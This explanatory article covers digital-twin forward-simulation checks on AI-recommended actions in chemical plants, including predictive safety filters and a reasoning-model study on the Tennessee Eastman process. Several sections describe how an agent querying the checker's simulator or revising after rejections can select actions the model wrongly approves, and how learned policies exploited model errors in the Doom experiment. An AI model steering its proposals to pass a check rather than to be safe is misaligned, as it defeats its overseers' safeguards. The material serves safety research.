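# Digital-twin forward simulation as a safety check on AI-recommended control actions

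## How a forward-simulation check works

A forward-simulation check is a safeguard for industrial plants in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends control actions. Before an action reaches the equipment, software runs a model of the plant forward in time to predict what the action would do. If the model predicts a shutdown, the software can block the action. The check can only block harm that the model predicts. Engineers have proposed such checks for chemical plants, power grids and nuclear reactors, and have tested some, mostly in simulation.

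### The layers of a process plant

Several layers of equipment and people keep a process plant within its limits. The lowest layer consists of automatic controllers, each of which measures a quantity, compares it with a target value called the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or heater to reduce the difference. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) describe a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Eight controllers run the plant, each updating once a minute. One of them holds the reactor at about 3 bar by opening and closing a hydrogen vent.

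Alarms come next, and they tell the operator that a measurement has left its normal range but do nothing to the plant. The operator has to work out the cause and respond, often while several alarms sound for a single fault. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, safety engineers usually assume that the operator of a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred.

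The last of these layers is the safety instrumented system, which carries out trips. A trip is an automatic protective shutdown of a plant or unit when a measured quantity crosses a hard limit. The margin is the distance between a plant variable and its trip limit. In the acetone plant, the highest allowed setpoint for reactor pressure is 3.4 bar. At 4.00 bar, the protective system cuts the heating and opens the vents. At 4.35 bar, it also restricts the feed and stops the plant.

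HSE asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system, for instance through separate sensors, wiring and logic. If both systems relied on the same pressure sensor and it wrongly read low, the controller would close the vent, the real pressure would climb, and the protective trip would never fire.

Trips make a plant safe, but a shutdown stops production, and process-safety incidents concentrate in the periods when a plant is stopping or starting up (Alhazmi, 2026, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*). There is often time to correct the problem between the first alarm and the trip, but conventional automation leaves most of that work to the operator. An AI agent is meant to help with that work. The agent is a program, in recent research usually one that runs on a large language model, that reads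 the alarms and trends, forms a diagnosis and proposes a response.

Such an agent sits above the automatic controllers and has less authority than the safety instrumented system. The agent in the acetone plant may change a setpoint, change the feed rate, start a standby pump or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling. It cannot move a valve directly, alter a trip limit or bypass a trip. A command that passes every check can still have no effect, because the safety system may override it or the valve it relies on may be stuck.

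*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging AI recommendations in industry, distinguishes three levels of agent autonomy. An advisory agent explains and recommends. A supervised agent proposes corrective actions for a person to approve. A constrained autonomous agent acts within preset bounds, and in that case the forward-simulation check may be the only review of an action before it takes effect.

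### Digital twins and other models

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) adopts a definition of simulation as an imitative representation of a system that could exist in the real world. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant that stays up to date with that plant's data. The definition in the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) also requires the twin to be able to predict, to inform decisions, and to interact with its physical counterpart in both directions. A forward-simulation check fits this definition well, since data flow from the plant into the model and the model's prediction determines whether a command goes back.

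Many checks use a model less complete than a full twin, such as a nominal model, which represents the plant as designed or normally run, without its current faults and disturbances. Even if it starts from recent temperatures and levels, it may represent a fouled heat exchanger as clean. Alhazmi uses a nominal model and describes it as an operator's simulator because, like the person in the control room, it has no access to the disturbance upsetting the plant.

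Other experiments use a matched twin, which has the same equations and current state as the plant it predicts. This is possible only when the plant is itself a simulation that researchers can copy. Vyas and Mercangöz start their predictions from a clone of the simulated plant that includes its active faults but leaves out events scheduled for later. This lets them study how a check decides without the complication of a bad model, but not how the same check would perform with an imperfect one. They still call the clone a digital twin, so readers cannot tell from the term alone which kind of model an experiment used.

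Plant-model mismatch is any difference between how the plant behaves and how its model predicts it will behave. Liu and David trace much of it to idealised assumptions that leave out friction, noise or sensor delays. A model that starts out accurate can also become inaccurate as the plant ages. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US cyber-security agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists process models drifting over time among the significant risks of bringing AI into industrial control.

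### The sequence of the check

Designs differ in detail, but Alhazmi specifies a complete one, and it serves well as the main thread.

In this design, the process begins when a new alarm or a routine check every two hours prompts the agent to make a proposal. The agent returns one diagnosis and one action, such as a new setpoint or a 25% cut in production, in a fixed format. The fixed format is needed because software cannot simulate free-text advice.

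Static checks, which need no simulation, come next. They test whether the action is on the permitted list, whether the new value is in the permitted range, whether the step is small enough, and whether enough time has passed since the last change. Misra and colleagues add further tests at this stage, including whether valid measurements support the action and whether the agent has the authority to take it. Failing any one of these tests rules the action out.

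Static checks take almost no computation, but they don't model the plant's dynamics. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a temperature setpoint that is valid as a number. The plant cannot reach it because the cooling valve is already fully open, and detecting this requires a simulation.

A forward simulation starts from the plant's current state, which instruments measure only partly. The simulated chemical plant in Alhazmi's study, for example, has 50 state variables and 41 measurements, all of them noisy. The software therefore uses the measurements to form a state estimate, its best reconstruction of the current state. If the estimate is wrong, the prediction will be too, even if every equation in the model is right.

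The software runs the model forward in time from that estimate twice, once with the proposed action and once with the hold action, which means making no change. Each run is called a rollout. The model includes the automatic controllers, since they will react to whatever the agent does. Both rollouts cover the same length of time, called the horizon, which is six hours in this design and 30 minutes in the acetone plant. Misra and colleagues fix the minimum horizon in advance so that the AI system cannot shorten it and exclude a delayed harm.

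These are shadow rollouts, which the checking software runs outside the agent's control to decide whether the action may go ahead. Alhazmi's agent can also query the simulator while deciding what to propose, but the checking software still does its own run.

Then comes the comparison. The software vetoes the action in any of three cases:

- the model predicts a trip under the action and none under the hold action;
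- the model predicts a trip under both, but more than 0.1 hours (six minutes) sooner under the action;
- the action takes a pressure or temperature margin below a preset floor by more than holding would.

An action that avoids all three goes to the plant. If the software rejects an action, it returns its reasons and the agent may revise once. Vyas and Mercangöz allow up to four proposals at each decision. Vyas and colleagues argue that an agent converges on an acceptable action much faster when the rejection states which limit the action would breach, by how much, and through which piece of equipment. In their design, an engineered safety fallback takes over once the attempts run out. A rejection leaves the automatic controllers and the safety instrumented system working as before.

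For actions that unfold slowly, Vyas and colleagues add monitoring after execution, which compares the plant's actual path with the predicted one.

Process engineers have long used forward prediction to choose actions in model predictive control. The controller searches for the sequence of moves with the best predicted result within the plant's limits, applies the first move, and repeats the calculation at the next interval. A forward-simulation check uses the model only to evaluate a single action proposed by another source. Engineers can prove some properties of such an evaluation under stricter conditions, but the basic check carries no formal guarantee.

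### Why the comparison is with holding

Vetoing every action for which the model predicts a trip would be simpler. That rule works when the plant is calm but fails when the plant is already in trouble, which is when the agent can help most.

Suppose the model predicts a trip in 20 minutes if nobody does anything, and the agent proposes a feed cut that would delay the trip to 50 minutes. A simple rule that rejects any action with a predicted trip would veto the feed cut. A check that compares the action with holding the current settings would allow it, giving the operator an extra half hour to find the failed pump. This check would also reject an action that brought the trip forward to 10 minutes.

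Designers can choose how strong the case for an action must be. Alhazmi's rule passes an action unless it looks clearly worse than holding, so a useless action can get through. When no proposal is predicted to achieve a full recovery, the twin-based check of Vyas and Mercangöz sends a partial remedy only if it improves on the no-action rollout. Holding can also be the right proposal. Misra and colleagues count holding, verifying a measurement and escalating to a person as legitimate actions when the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority.

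Comparing the two rollouts also has the advantage that if the model omits an effect that changes both equally, the difference between them is still correct. But a trip limit is a fixed value, so the omitted effect can push the real plant past it even when both rollouts stay well within it.

### A vessel with a leak

Take a vessel whose liquid level stands at 40% and which trips at 10%. The agent proposes an action that, in the model, drains the vessel by 0.3 percentage points a minute. The horizon is 60 minutes. Under the hold action the modelled level stays at 40%. Under the proposed action it falls to

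40 − 0.3 × 60 = 22%,

which is 12 points above the limit. The action passes.

The real vessel has a leak that is missing from the model and also removes 0.3 points a minute. Together, the drain and the leak lower the level by 0.6 points a minute, so it falls from 40% to the 10% trip point in 50 minutes. If the agent had done nothing, the leak alone would have taken 100 minutes to cause the trip, so the action halves the time available to find the leak. This is a false pass, meaning that the check approves an action that causes harm in the real plant.

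| Run | Level after 60 minutes | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| Model, draining | 22% | at 100 minutes |
| Model, holding | 40% | none |
| Real plant, draining | already tripped | at 50 minutes |
| Real plant, holding | 22% | at 100 minutes |

If the model had included the leak, the check would have predicted a trip at 50 minutes under the drain and none within the hour under holding, and it would have vetoed the drain. The 12-point margin over the 60-minute horizon can absorb any unmodelled loss below 0.2 points a minute without a trip, but the leak in the example is larger than that.

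The table also shows a second problem, unrelated to the leak. Even in the model, the drain causes a trip at 100 minutes, but the check misses it because the simulation ends at 60. With a two-hour horizon, the check would have vetoed the action even though the model was wrong. Whether a 60-minute horizon is too short depends on whether someone will stop the drain in time.

New measurements can make up for some of the model's error. Twenty-five minutes into the drain, the model's original prediction puts the level at 32.5%, but the instrument reads 25%. The gap is evidence of an outflow missing from the model. A new rollout from 25%, still without the leak, predicts a trip in 50 minutes. This is within the horizon, so the check gives a warning, but the plant actually has only 25 minutes left. If the agent stops the drain at once, the leak alone takes another 50 minutes to lower the level to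 10%, and the trip comes 75 minutes after the drain began instead of 50.

Mismatch can also cause a false veto, in which the check blocks an action that would have been harmless or helpful. In this example, the same vessel is at 40% and also has a high-level trip at 85%. The agent proposes to drain it by 0.6 points a minute. The model predicts a trip at 50 minutes under the action and none under holding, so the software vetoes the action. But in the real plant, a valve that should be shut is letting in 0.6 points a minute, which the model doesn't include. The drain would have balanced this inflow and held the level at 40%. Without the drain, the level reaches 85% after 75 minutes and the vessel trips.

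A false veto can occur even when the model is correct. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that acceptance conditions can be so restrictive that they reject beneficial actions. Suppose the vessel's engineers, worried about leaks, require that the predicted level never fall below 25%. This rule would have prevented the false pass by blocking the first drain, which reached 22% in the model. It would also block the same drain in a vessel with no leak, where an hour of draining would have done no harm.

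## The predictive safety filter and what it can prove

Engineers can prove that a plant stays within its limits if they replace the basic check with a stricter design called the predictive safety filter. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control a machine by trial and error and so sometimes tries a harmful input. The filter sits between the program and the machine and changes an input only when it cannot otherwise guarantee safety. The mathematics does not depend on the source of the input, which could also be a student driver, another of the paper's examples, or an AI agent that proposes setpoints.

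### The optimisation problem

The filter works in time steps. At each step it receives a proposed input, p, and searches for a sequence of N inputs, u(0), u(1) and so on up to u(N − 1), of which it will apply only u(0). Let x(i) stand for the state that the model predicts i steps ahead, and f for the model itself, which turns a state and an input into the next state. The filter chooses the inputs that minimise the distance between u(0) and p, subject to these conditions:

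- x(0) is the plant's present state;
- x(i + 1) = f(x(i), u(i)) for every i from 0 to N − 1;
- x(i) and u(i) are within the plant's limits for every i from 0 to N − 1;
- x(N) is in S.

S is the terminal safe set, a set of states from which a known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) suggests using the neighbourhood of a stable steady state, or any set for which engineers already have a safe controller, even if that set is very cautious. In a process plant, the obvious candidate is the region around normal operation where the automatic controllers can keep the plant by themselves. A small S is easier to verify, but fewer plans can reach it, so the filter interferes more often.

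If the conditions allow u(0) = p, the filter applies the proposed input unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest input that meets them. In both cases the rest of the sequence is a backup plan that leads from the next state into S. The filter normally discards most of this plan because it computes a new one at the next step.

Unlike the rollouts described earlier, which hold the proposed action for the whole horizon, the filter applies the agent's input for one step and uses the remaining steps only to reach safety. An input can therefore pass even if repeating it for an hour would cause a trip, as long as the plant can still reach S after one step.

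### Why safety now implies safety at the next step

Suppose for now that the model is exact and the problem has a solution when the filter starts. The proof then takes five steps.

1. The filter has a plan that leads through x(1), x(2) and so on to x(N), which is in S. It applies u(0).
2. Because the model is exact, the plant arrives at x(1). The plan required x(1) to be within the limits, so the plant is safe.
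3. The agent makes a new proposal. If the problem has a solution from the new state, the filter applies the first input of that solution and has a fresh backup plan.
4. If it has no solution, the old plan still works. Its remaining inputs, u(1) to u(N − 1), lead from x(1) to S in N − 1 steps without breaking a limit. The filter therefore solves the problem with a horizon one step shorter, which must have a solution.
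5. If the full problem stays unsolvable, the horizon shrinks by one at each step until the plant is in S, where the known controller takes over and keeps it safe.

Step 4 is needed because S only has to be a safe place to start from. The controller may take the plant out of S as long as the plant stays within the limits, so a plan that ends in S cannot always be extended by one step and still end in S.

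The proof doesn't depend on what the agent proposes, so the plant would stay within its limits even if the agent proposed the worst possible input every time.

### Tightening the constraints

Real models have errors. If engineers know how large the error in one step can be, they can keep the proof by using constraint tightening, which means making the filter plan to stricter limits than the real ones.

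Suppose a vessel has a low-level trip at 10%. Its engineers give the filter a lower limit of 12%, a horizon of five ten-minute steps, and a model in which the next level equals the present level plus an input u between −6 and +6 percentage points. An ordinary level controller can hold the level anywhere between 25% and 70%, so that range is the terminal safe set. The real level can differ from the prediction by at most 1 percentage point per step.

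The level is 18%, and the agent proposes to drain 5.5 points. The model predicts a level of 12.5%, from which the vessel could refill to above 25% in three steps, so a filter without tightening would approve the drain. But the real level could end up at 11.5%, below the 12% limit. With tightening, the level predicted one step ahead must be at least 13%, so the filter cuts the drain to 5 points. The level then cannot fall below 12%.

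Predictions further ahead need a larger allowance because errors add up. If nothing corrected them, the allowance would grow by 1 point per step and reach 36 points over a six-hour horizon, which would make the filter useless. But the filter gets a new measurement at every step and can use it to correct deviations from the plan. If these corrections halve any deviation in each step, the allowance is 1 point after one step, 1 + 0.5 after two and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 after three, and it never reaches 2.

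| Steps ahead | Allowance (points) | Lowest level the plan may predict | Level in a backup plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 13.8% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 1.88 | 13.9% | 28.9% |
| 5 | 1.94 | 26.9% (terminal safe set) | 33.9% |

The backup plan refills at slightly under 6 points per step, which leaves some capacity for corrections. Suppose the actual level after the first step is 12% instead of 13%. The old plan included 5.5 points of refilling in the next step, but the filter can use 6. This brings the predicted level to 18%, half a point below the old plan's level and well above the limit. With its corrections, the old plan is again a valid backup, and the proof still holds.

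In general, if e is the largest error in one step and c is the fraction of a deviation that remains after a step of correction, the allowance i steps ahead is

e × (1 − cⁱ) / (1 − c).

Wabersich and Zeilinger's formula has this form, and they prove that for any chosen amount of tightening there is some error size small enough for the filter to keep the system safe at all future times, with a probability that the designer sets. The error must stay within its bound at every future step with that same probability, which is a demanding condition for a plant that runs for years.

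Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that a learning program had to swing from hanging to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. The terminal safe set was a region near the hanging position, where the motor could switch off. The program broke limits without the filter, but with it learned the swing in eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking any. However, they chose the amount of tightening by running simulations, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have derived it from a known error bound. By the formula, their values also cut the allowed range by about 38% at the end of the 20-step horizon.

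Process engineers may not have an error bound. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies a predictive filter to the continuous production of a monoclonal antibody. The method learns how large the safety margin should be, aiming for few violations without too much caution. This is practical, but the paper does not prove that the filtered process remains stable.

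### What fails if the bound is wrong

The leak in the earlier example removes 0.3 points a minute, or 3 points in a ten-minute step, three times the error this vessel's filter allows for. The filter still approves a 5-point drain from 18% and predicts a level of 13%, but the level falls to 10% and the vessel trips. The calculation gives no warning because every condition holds in the model.

A smaller error can disable the filter in a different way. Suppose the level ends up at 11.5%, just below the 12% limit. The plant has not tripped, and refilling would correct the problem. But the optimisation problem requires the present state to be within the limits too, so it has no solution at any horizon, and the proof no longer identifies a safe input. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail.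 They add a second optimisation problem that permits but penalises violations, always has a solution, and steers the system back to where the original filter works. It cannot undo a trip that has already happened.

The terminal safe set can also be wrong. The level controller in the example can hold the vessel between 25% and 70% only while its valve works. If the valve has stuck, the backup plan ends in a state that is no longer safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) limits a filter's guarantee to its model, uncertainty assumptions and safe set.

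A bound on the gap between a model and a simulator can be wrong if it rests on a false assumption. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller from earlier work that allowed for the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. The earlier work had assumed that the simulator would respond identically every time, but the simulator included random effects. When they ran the controller 1,000 times from the same starting point, the simulated robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs.

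### What a fixed-horizon rollout proves

Even with an exact model and an exact starting state, a rollout proves only that the plant will not trip within the horizon. For example, a reactor may end a 30-minute rollout 5 degrees below its temperature trip, with its cooling fully on and its temperature still rising. The action passes the rollout check, although no later action could prevent the trip. The predictive safety filter would reject the action, because no backup plan leads from that state to a terminal safe set.

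A longer horizon helps, but it only postpones the problem and gives the model's errors more time to grow. Comparing the action with the hold action doesn't help, since both rollouts stop at the same moment.

Some systems nevertheless do well without a terminal safe set. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) describes a filter for a self-parking car that predicts only one or two seconds ahead and places no condition on the final state. In 100 simulated parking scenarios, the car never hit anything, and it reached a parking place in 98 with the one-second horizon and 99 with the two-second horizon.

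The parking task is unusually easy to keep safe, however, because the obstacles don't move and the simulated car can drop from full speed to zero in a single step of 0.1 seconds. Whenever the filter has found a collision-free plan, braking at the next step is therefore a safe backup, even though the problem doesn't explicitly include one. A chemical reactor can't be stopped so quickly, because it can go on producing heat after its feed has stopped. A checker for a reactor has to show explicitly that the reactor can be returned to a safe state.

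### Selection

The filter's proof depends on a bound on the model's error that holds for every state and input, so the proof applies no matter what proposes the action. Even an agent that deliberately searched for the model's worst error could not find one larger than the bound.

Good average accuracy offers no such protection, because a model may be accurate for most actions and badly wrong for a few. An agent that looks for actions that do well in the model will find both good actions and actions the model wrongly favours, and it cannot tell them apart. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value.

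Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The action with the highest estimate will, on average, look about 1.54 standard deviations better than it is. With three actions, the figure is 0.85. The model isn't biased for any single action, so a test on randomly chosen actions wouldn't reveal this overestimate.

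In a plant, this can decide whether an action passes. Suppose ten actions would each leave a true margin of 5 points, the check requires a predicted margin of 8, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. An action chosen without consulting the model has about a 7% chance of passing. If the agent tries all ten in the model and proposes the one with the largest predicted margin, the chance is about 50%. An agent that can query its checker's simulator, as Alhazmi's can, can search this way before it proposes anything.

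Repeated proposals have a similar effect, even if the agent never sees the model. Suppose a harmful action has a 2% chance of passing, and the agent makes up to four proposals, all of them harmful. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

The 7.8% figure assumes that the model's errors on the four proposals are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the proposals are small variations on one action, the model will probably make the same error on all of them, and the chance stays close to 2%. The chance could be well above 7.8% if the agent uses the reasons for each rejection to find something that passes.

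Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it was correct. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, because the tasks that needed many attempts were harder and a pass on them was more likely to be false. When false passes were penalized, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. Plant control is a different problem, but the same reasoning suggests treating an action that passes on the fourth attempt with more suspicion than one that passes on the first.

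Repeating the same check does not fix its errors. A rollout without random elements gives the same result every time, and even when a checker's results vary, repetition can make them worse. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing a single check, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. One check passes 47% of the wrong answers. A majority vote over very many checks passes 60%, because it almost always approves an answer that is more likely than not to pass a single check.

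### Policies that exploited their models

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. Researchers often train a policy inside a learned model because this takes fewer resources than training on the real system. The policy sometimes comes to depend on the model's errors, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

An early demonstration used the video game Doom. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a scene in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, then trained a policy entirely inside that imitation. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the policy found two tricks that don't exist in the real game. It found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing at all in some runs, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed.

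Ha and Schmidhuber then varied how much randomness the model contained, through a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | not applicable | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, a policy that scored almost perfectly in the model did worse in the real game than random moves. The policy's search only partly explains this, because at that setting the modelled monsters never fired, whatever the player did. A checker using this model would therefore have passed every action. Adding randomness made the model harder to exploit, and the policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the model.

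Better models will not entirely remove the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that, over large sets of policies, essentially every model has such a pair unless it ranks all the policies correctly or treats them all as equal. The theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists. An agent may never find it, and the reversal may be tiny or have nothing to do with a trip. The paper then allows small reversals and derives a safe horizon within which larger ones cannot occur.

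Some evidence suggests that short horizons help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual results on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link arm, which it tentatively credits to a short horizon and to replanning at every step. The comparison covered only one task and 30 test episodes. A checker for a slow plant also needs a horizon long enough to catch delayed trips.

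A different remedy is to keep plans away from states and actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter already has a condition of this kind. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, apply it to a model made of several neural networks. Where the networks' predictions disagree, they probably had too little training data, so the filter rules out any plan that goes there. In simulated tests with a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone, this filter allowed fewer violations during learning than an earlier one without the condition. The improvement was greater for the cart and the drone, which have more variables and so probably more places for a model to be wrong. To make the filter practical, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified it in ways that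 gave up the formal guarantee. Also, if none of the networks was trained on data that includes a leak, they may all predict the same wrong level, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

### Statistical bounds on the model's error

The filter's proof needs an error bound, which a plant's engineers can rarely derive from physics. Much recent work instead estimates the bound from data with conformal prediction, a statistical method that doesn't assume the errors follow a particular distribution.

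Suppose engineers have 99 past runs of a plant, with the model's prediction for each. For every run, they record the largest gap between the predicted and actual level, then sort the gaps by size. The 95th smallest gap is the bound. The largest gap in the next run has at least a 95% probability of staying within it. In general, with n past runs and an accepted failure rate of α, the bound is the gap at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list.

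Scoring each run as a whole requires far fewer past runs than bounding the error at each step separately and adding up the chances of failure. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes the step-by-step approach as naive. For a total failure rate of 5% over 36 steps, each step could fail at most once in 720 runs under that approach, which requires at least 719 past runs. With one score per run, 19 are enough, although the bound is then the largest gap in the data. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses whole runs to bound the error of a state estimate. This requires past runs in which the full state is known, so engineers whose instruments measure only part of the state would have to get those runs from a simulator.

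Conformal prediction can also set the threshold of a check directly. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot handles a bottle that it must not spill. Software runs a learned model forward for each proposed sequence of movements and takes the highest spill probability along the rollout. If that probability is below a threshold calibrated on earlier data, the robot carries out the movements. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over.

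These guarantees all require the new run to be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning roughly that it comes from the same process and could have appeared anywhere among them. Selection breaks this condition. For example, the past runs may come from human operators, while the new action comes from an agent that searched the model for an action with a good predicted outcome. Suppose the agent chooses among ten candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of an error beyond the bound. There is about a 40% chance that at least one has such an error, and if the error makes that action look good, the agent will tend to choose it.

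Engineers can reduce the problem by calibrating on runs where the agent and the check are both active, and recalibrating when either changes. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* explicitly requires its calibration runs and future runs to share the same closed-loop process. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) adds a calibrated boundary around the region its data cover and keeps plans inside it. This stops an agent from going far outside the data, but within the region the agent can still choose the actions on which the model errs most.

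A bound that holds everywhere would solve the selection problem. Sangeerth and colleagues obtain one by sampling states densely enough that every possible state is close to a sample, comparing the model with the simulator at each sample under every permitted input, and adding an allowance for how much either could change between samples. The result limits the gap between model and simulator for all states and inputs at a stated confidence. However, it covers only the average of the simulator's random outcomes, and it treats the simulator as a stand-in for the real robot. The number of samples also grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Ten sample values for each of the 50 state variables in Alhazmi's plant would mean 10⁵⁰ states.

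## A reasoning model supervising a simulated chemical plant

In August 2026, Alhazmi reported a test of a complete forward-simulation check on a simulated chemical plant. The agent was a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Four versions of the agent supervised the plant for a total of 156 episodes. The plant tripped in three episodes, and the check had approved every action the agent took in them. In the main version's 39 episodes, the forward simulation never vetoed an action.

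### The Tennessee Eastman process

The plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, a test problem that control engineers have shared since the early 1990s. Downs and Vogel published it as a simulation in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (1993) so that others could develop and compare control methods. Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali updated the software in 2015, and in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* they consider the process's main strength to be that it is based on a real one.

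Four gases, labelled A, C, D and E, react to form two liquid products, G and H. One reaction makes G from A, C and D, and another makes H from A, C and E. Both give off heat. *The revised Tennessee Eastman process simulator as testbed for SPC and DoE* describes five main units. The gases react in a reactor, a condenser cools what comes out, and a separator splits the liquid from the remaining vapour. A compressor sends part of that vapour back to the reactor, and the plant vents the rest. A stripper removes leftover reactants from the liquid product.

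Because of the recycling, a small imbalance in the feed can build up over hours. The two main reactions use A and C in equal amounts. If the feed supplies more of one than the reactions use, the surplus recirculates, and the pressure rises unless the vent removes the surplus fast enough.

The plant can't run without controllers. From Downs and Vogel's standard operating point, according to Bathelt and colleagues, an uncontrolled simulation lasts at most 3.16 hours before it shuts down. The plant trips when any of five quantities crosses a limit:

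| Quantity | Trip limit |
|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | above 3,000 kPa (gauge) |
| Reactor temperature | above 175 °C |
| Reactor liquid | below 2 m³ or above 24 m³ |
| Separator liquid | below 1 m³ or above 12 m³ |
| Stripper liquid | below 1 m³ or above 8 m³ |

The trips act on the true simulated values, while the controllers and the agent get noisy measurements. A faulty sensor therefore cannot prevent a trip, although it could in a real plant.

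The automatic controllers follow a strategy that Ricker published in 1996. It includes composition trims, which correct the balance of reactants going into the reactor, and constraint overrides, which take over from the ordinary controllers when the plant nears a limit. The reference controller has both on, as in Ricker's design. Alhazmi's baseline leaves both off, and the agent starts with that baseline and can switch on either one.

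The 2015 revision also allowed a plant and its checking simulation to run side by side. In the older code, all copies of the model shared one set of stored data, so a second copy would have overwritten the first copy's data. Bathelt and colleagues gave each copy its own data. Alhazmi uses an independent implementation of the revised process.

### What the agent receives and what it may do

The software waits at least 15 minutes between calls to the agent and makes at most 12 calls in a 48-hour episode. If the routine checks every two hours count towards that limit, the software reaches it within 24 hours, and the plant runs on the agent's last settings for the rest of the episode.

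At each call, the agent receives a summary of the past four hours of measurements. It lists the active alarms, the trends, any valves that are fully open or fully closed, and how soon each variable would reach its limit at its current rate of change. It also includes the plant's predicted path under the hold action, a comparison of the plant's recent behaviour with the process model, and a flag showing whether the agent's recent actions have had the predicted effect.

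The agent then picks one diagnosis from a list of twelve, such as a feed-composition upset, a sticking valve or "unknown". It also picks one action:

- change one of nine setpoints, within a permitted range and step size;
- switch on the composition trims or the constraint overrides, which then stay on;
- start one of four pre-audited procedures, which are a 25% production cut, a 50% production cut, a step down in pressure, and a move to the lowest stable production rate;
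- make no change;
- order an orderly shutdown, which the study counts as a failure.

An accepted action takes effect three minutes later, to allow for the time a decision takes.

The agent's instructions rank its priorities as process safety, equipment, availability, quality and cost, in that order. Under these instructions, the agent should simulate before it acts and leave alone any disturbance that will correct itself. Alhazmi gave the agent a description of the plant but did not train it on the plant or give it worked examples.

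### One simulator for the agent and the checker

The agent can try an action in a simulator before proposing it. The simulator returns whether the plant stays within its limits, the time to any trip, the smallest margins, and the product composition. When the agent proposes changing a setpoint or switching on a trim or override, the checking software runs a six-hour shadow rollout on a separate copy of the same nominal model. According to Alhazmi's description, the validator applies only static checks to the four pre-audited procedures.

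The software vetoes a proposal if the model predicts that it would cause a trip that holding would avoid, cause a trip more than 0.1 hours (six minutes) sooner than holding would, or push a pressure or temperature margin further below its floor than holding would. The margin condition doesn't cover vessel levels, so a proposal that drains or fills a vessel passes unless the model predicts a level trip within six hours. For example, a setpoint change would pass even if the model predicted that it would take the stripper from 4 m³ to 1.1 m³, just above its trip limit of 1 m³.

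The simulator also lacks the true disturbance, so the agent's tool uses the last value the software could infer for the whole run. This value may be roughly right for a steady disturbance that has already affected the measurements, but it will be inaccurate for one that keeps changing.

The shadow rollout is a weaker check when it uses the same model as the agent's own simulation. Suppose the nominal model wrongly predicts that an action is safe. The agent simulates the action, gets a good result and proposes it. The checker then runs the same model and gets the same result. The shadow rollout can stop an agent that skipped the simulation or ignored its result, but it can't catch an error in the shared model. The agent can even come to favour actions the model gets wrong, through the selection effect described earlier.

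### Thirteen scenarios

Alhazmi built 13 scenarios in three groups. In five, the baseline controllers can handle a disturbance to the plant, so the agent should not intervene. In another five, the plant always reaches the reactor-pressure trip under the baseline controllers, but the reference controller keeps it running. The last three are product-grade changes that the baseline controllers cannot follow.

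One disturbance appears in both of the first two groups. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis on the same process, defines it as a loss of the feed of A. The baseline withstands it at normal production but trips at maximum production.

Alhazmi fixed the severity of every disturbance before running any language model, and ran each of the 13 scenarios with three noise seeds, which determine the random errors in the measurements. Every configuration was tested on the same 39 episodes.

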